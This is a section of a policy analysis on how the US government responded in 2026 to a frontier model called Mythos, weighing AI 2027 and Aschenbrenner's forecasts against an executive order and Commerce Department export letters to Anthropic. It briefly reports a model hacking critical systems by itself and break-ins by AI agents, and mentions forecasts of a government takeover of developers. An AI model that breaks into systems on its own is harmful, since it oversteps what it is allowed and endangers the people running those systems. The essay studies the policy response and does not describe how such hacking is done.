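### Vindication, improvisation or continuity?

The scenario writers can claim to have foreseen the shock. Aschenbrenner thought a model that hacked critical systems by itself might make Washington take AI seriously, and Mythos came close to that. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected officials to be most interested in hacking and the executive branch to act with little involvement from Congress, and both happened.

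Events differed from both forecasts, in which officials conclude that the companies can't protect their models from spies and impose security rules that lead towards a takeover. In 2026 officials worried mainly about what customers could do with a model, and they left the protection of weights to the companies even though OpenAI and Anthropic were still no better than level 3 on RAND's scale. The break-ins by AI agents led to a set of promises. The government also didn't partner with Anthropic, the company with the most alarming model. It had blacklisted Anthropic months earlier, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

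It is too early to call the forecasts wrong. *AI 2027* predicted only the first direct defence contracts by the end of 2026, and Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. His forecast will have failed if, by the end of 2028, the government has neither imposed security requirements on any developer nor taken joint control of one. The scenarios have so far been right about what would alarm officials, but there is little evidence yet that officials will respond as predicted.

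Executive Order 14409 follows fairly closely from the plan. In July 2025 the White House had warned that frontier models might pose new hacking risks, asked for tests in partnership with developers, and wanted companies and agencies to share information about threats. The June order added deadlines, a classified threshold and more powerful agencies. The Congressional Research Service found that the order broadly continued an approach based on voluntary tests and partnerships.

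But the plan doesn't explain the letter of 12 June. The White House had wanted to sell American AI to every country willing to join its alliance, yet Lutnick cut those countries off along with China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the letter a remarkable contrast with the administration's hands-off record on exports of AI models. It suggested as an explanation that a government unwilling to write general safety rules may have only private, one-off orders to use.

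The year as a whole is better described as improvisation than as tightening control. Trump cancelled one version of the order and signed another 12 days later. The government had approved Fable 5, according to a person close to Anthropic, but the Commerce Department restricted it three days after its release. The department reversed itself within three weeks without publishing a standard that another company could follow. Even Kessler, defending the letter, told Congress he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

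The deregulatory policy did change somewhat, however. Kessler also said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A developer thinking of refusing early access has to consider that it might get a letter like the one Anthropic received. The other developer's staged release on 26 June shows how that pressure may work. That company may have wanted a cautious launch anyway, but it was following a government request two weeks after its rival had lost its newest models worldwide.

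Anthropic had cooperated and received the letter anyway. If taking part doesn't protect a company, fear of the letter is a poor reason to take part. The department could fix this by publishing a list of the abilities that concern it. Mayer Brown suggested doing so through a temporary category in the export rules for newly controlled technology, which would apply to every developer.

Whether the scheme is really voluntary will become clear when a developer refuses the 30 days and releases a model that the NSA considers covered. If the Commerce Department does nothing, the scheme is voluntary, as described in the order. If the department sends another letter, the government will in practice have a licensing system, based on a legal theory that no court has yet approved.
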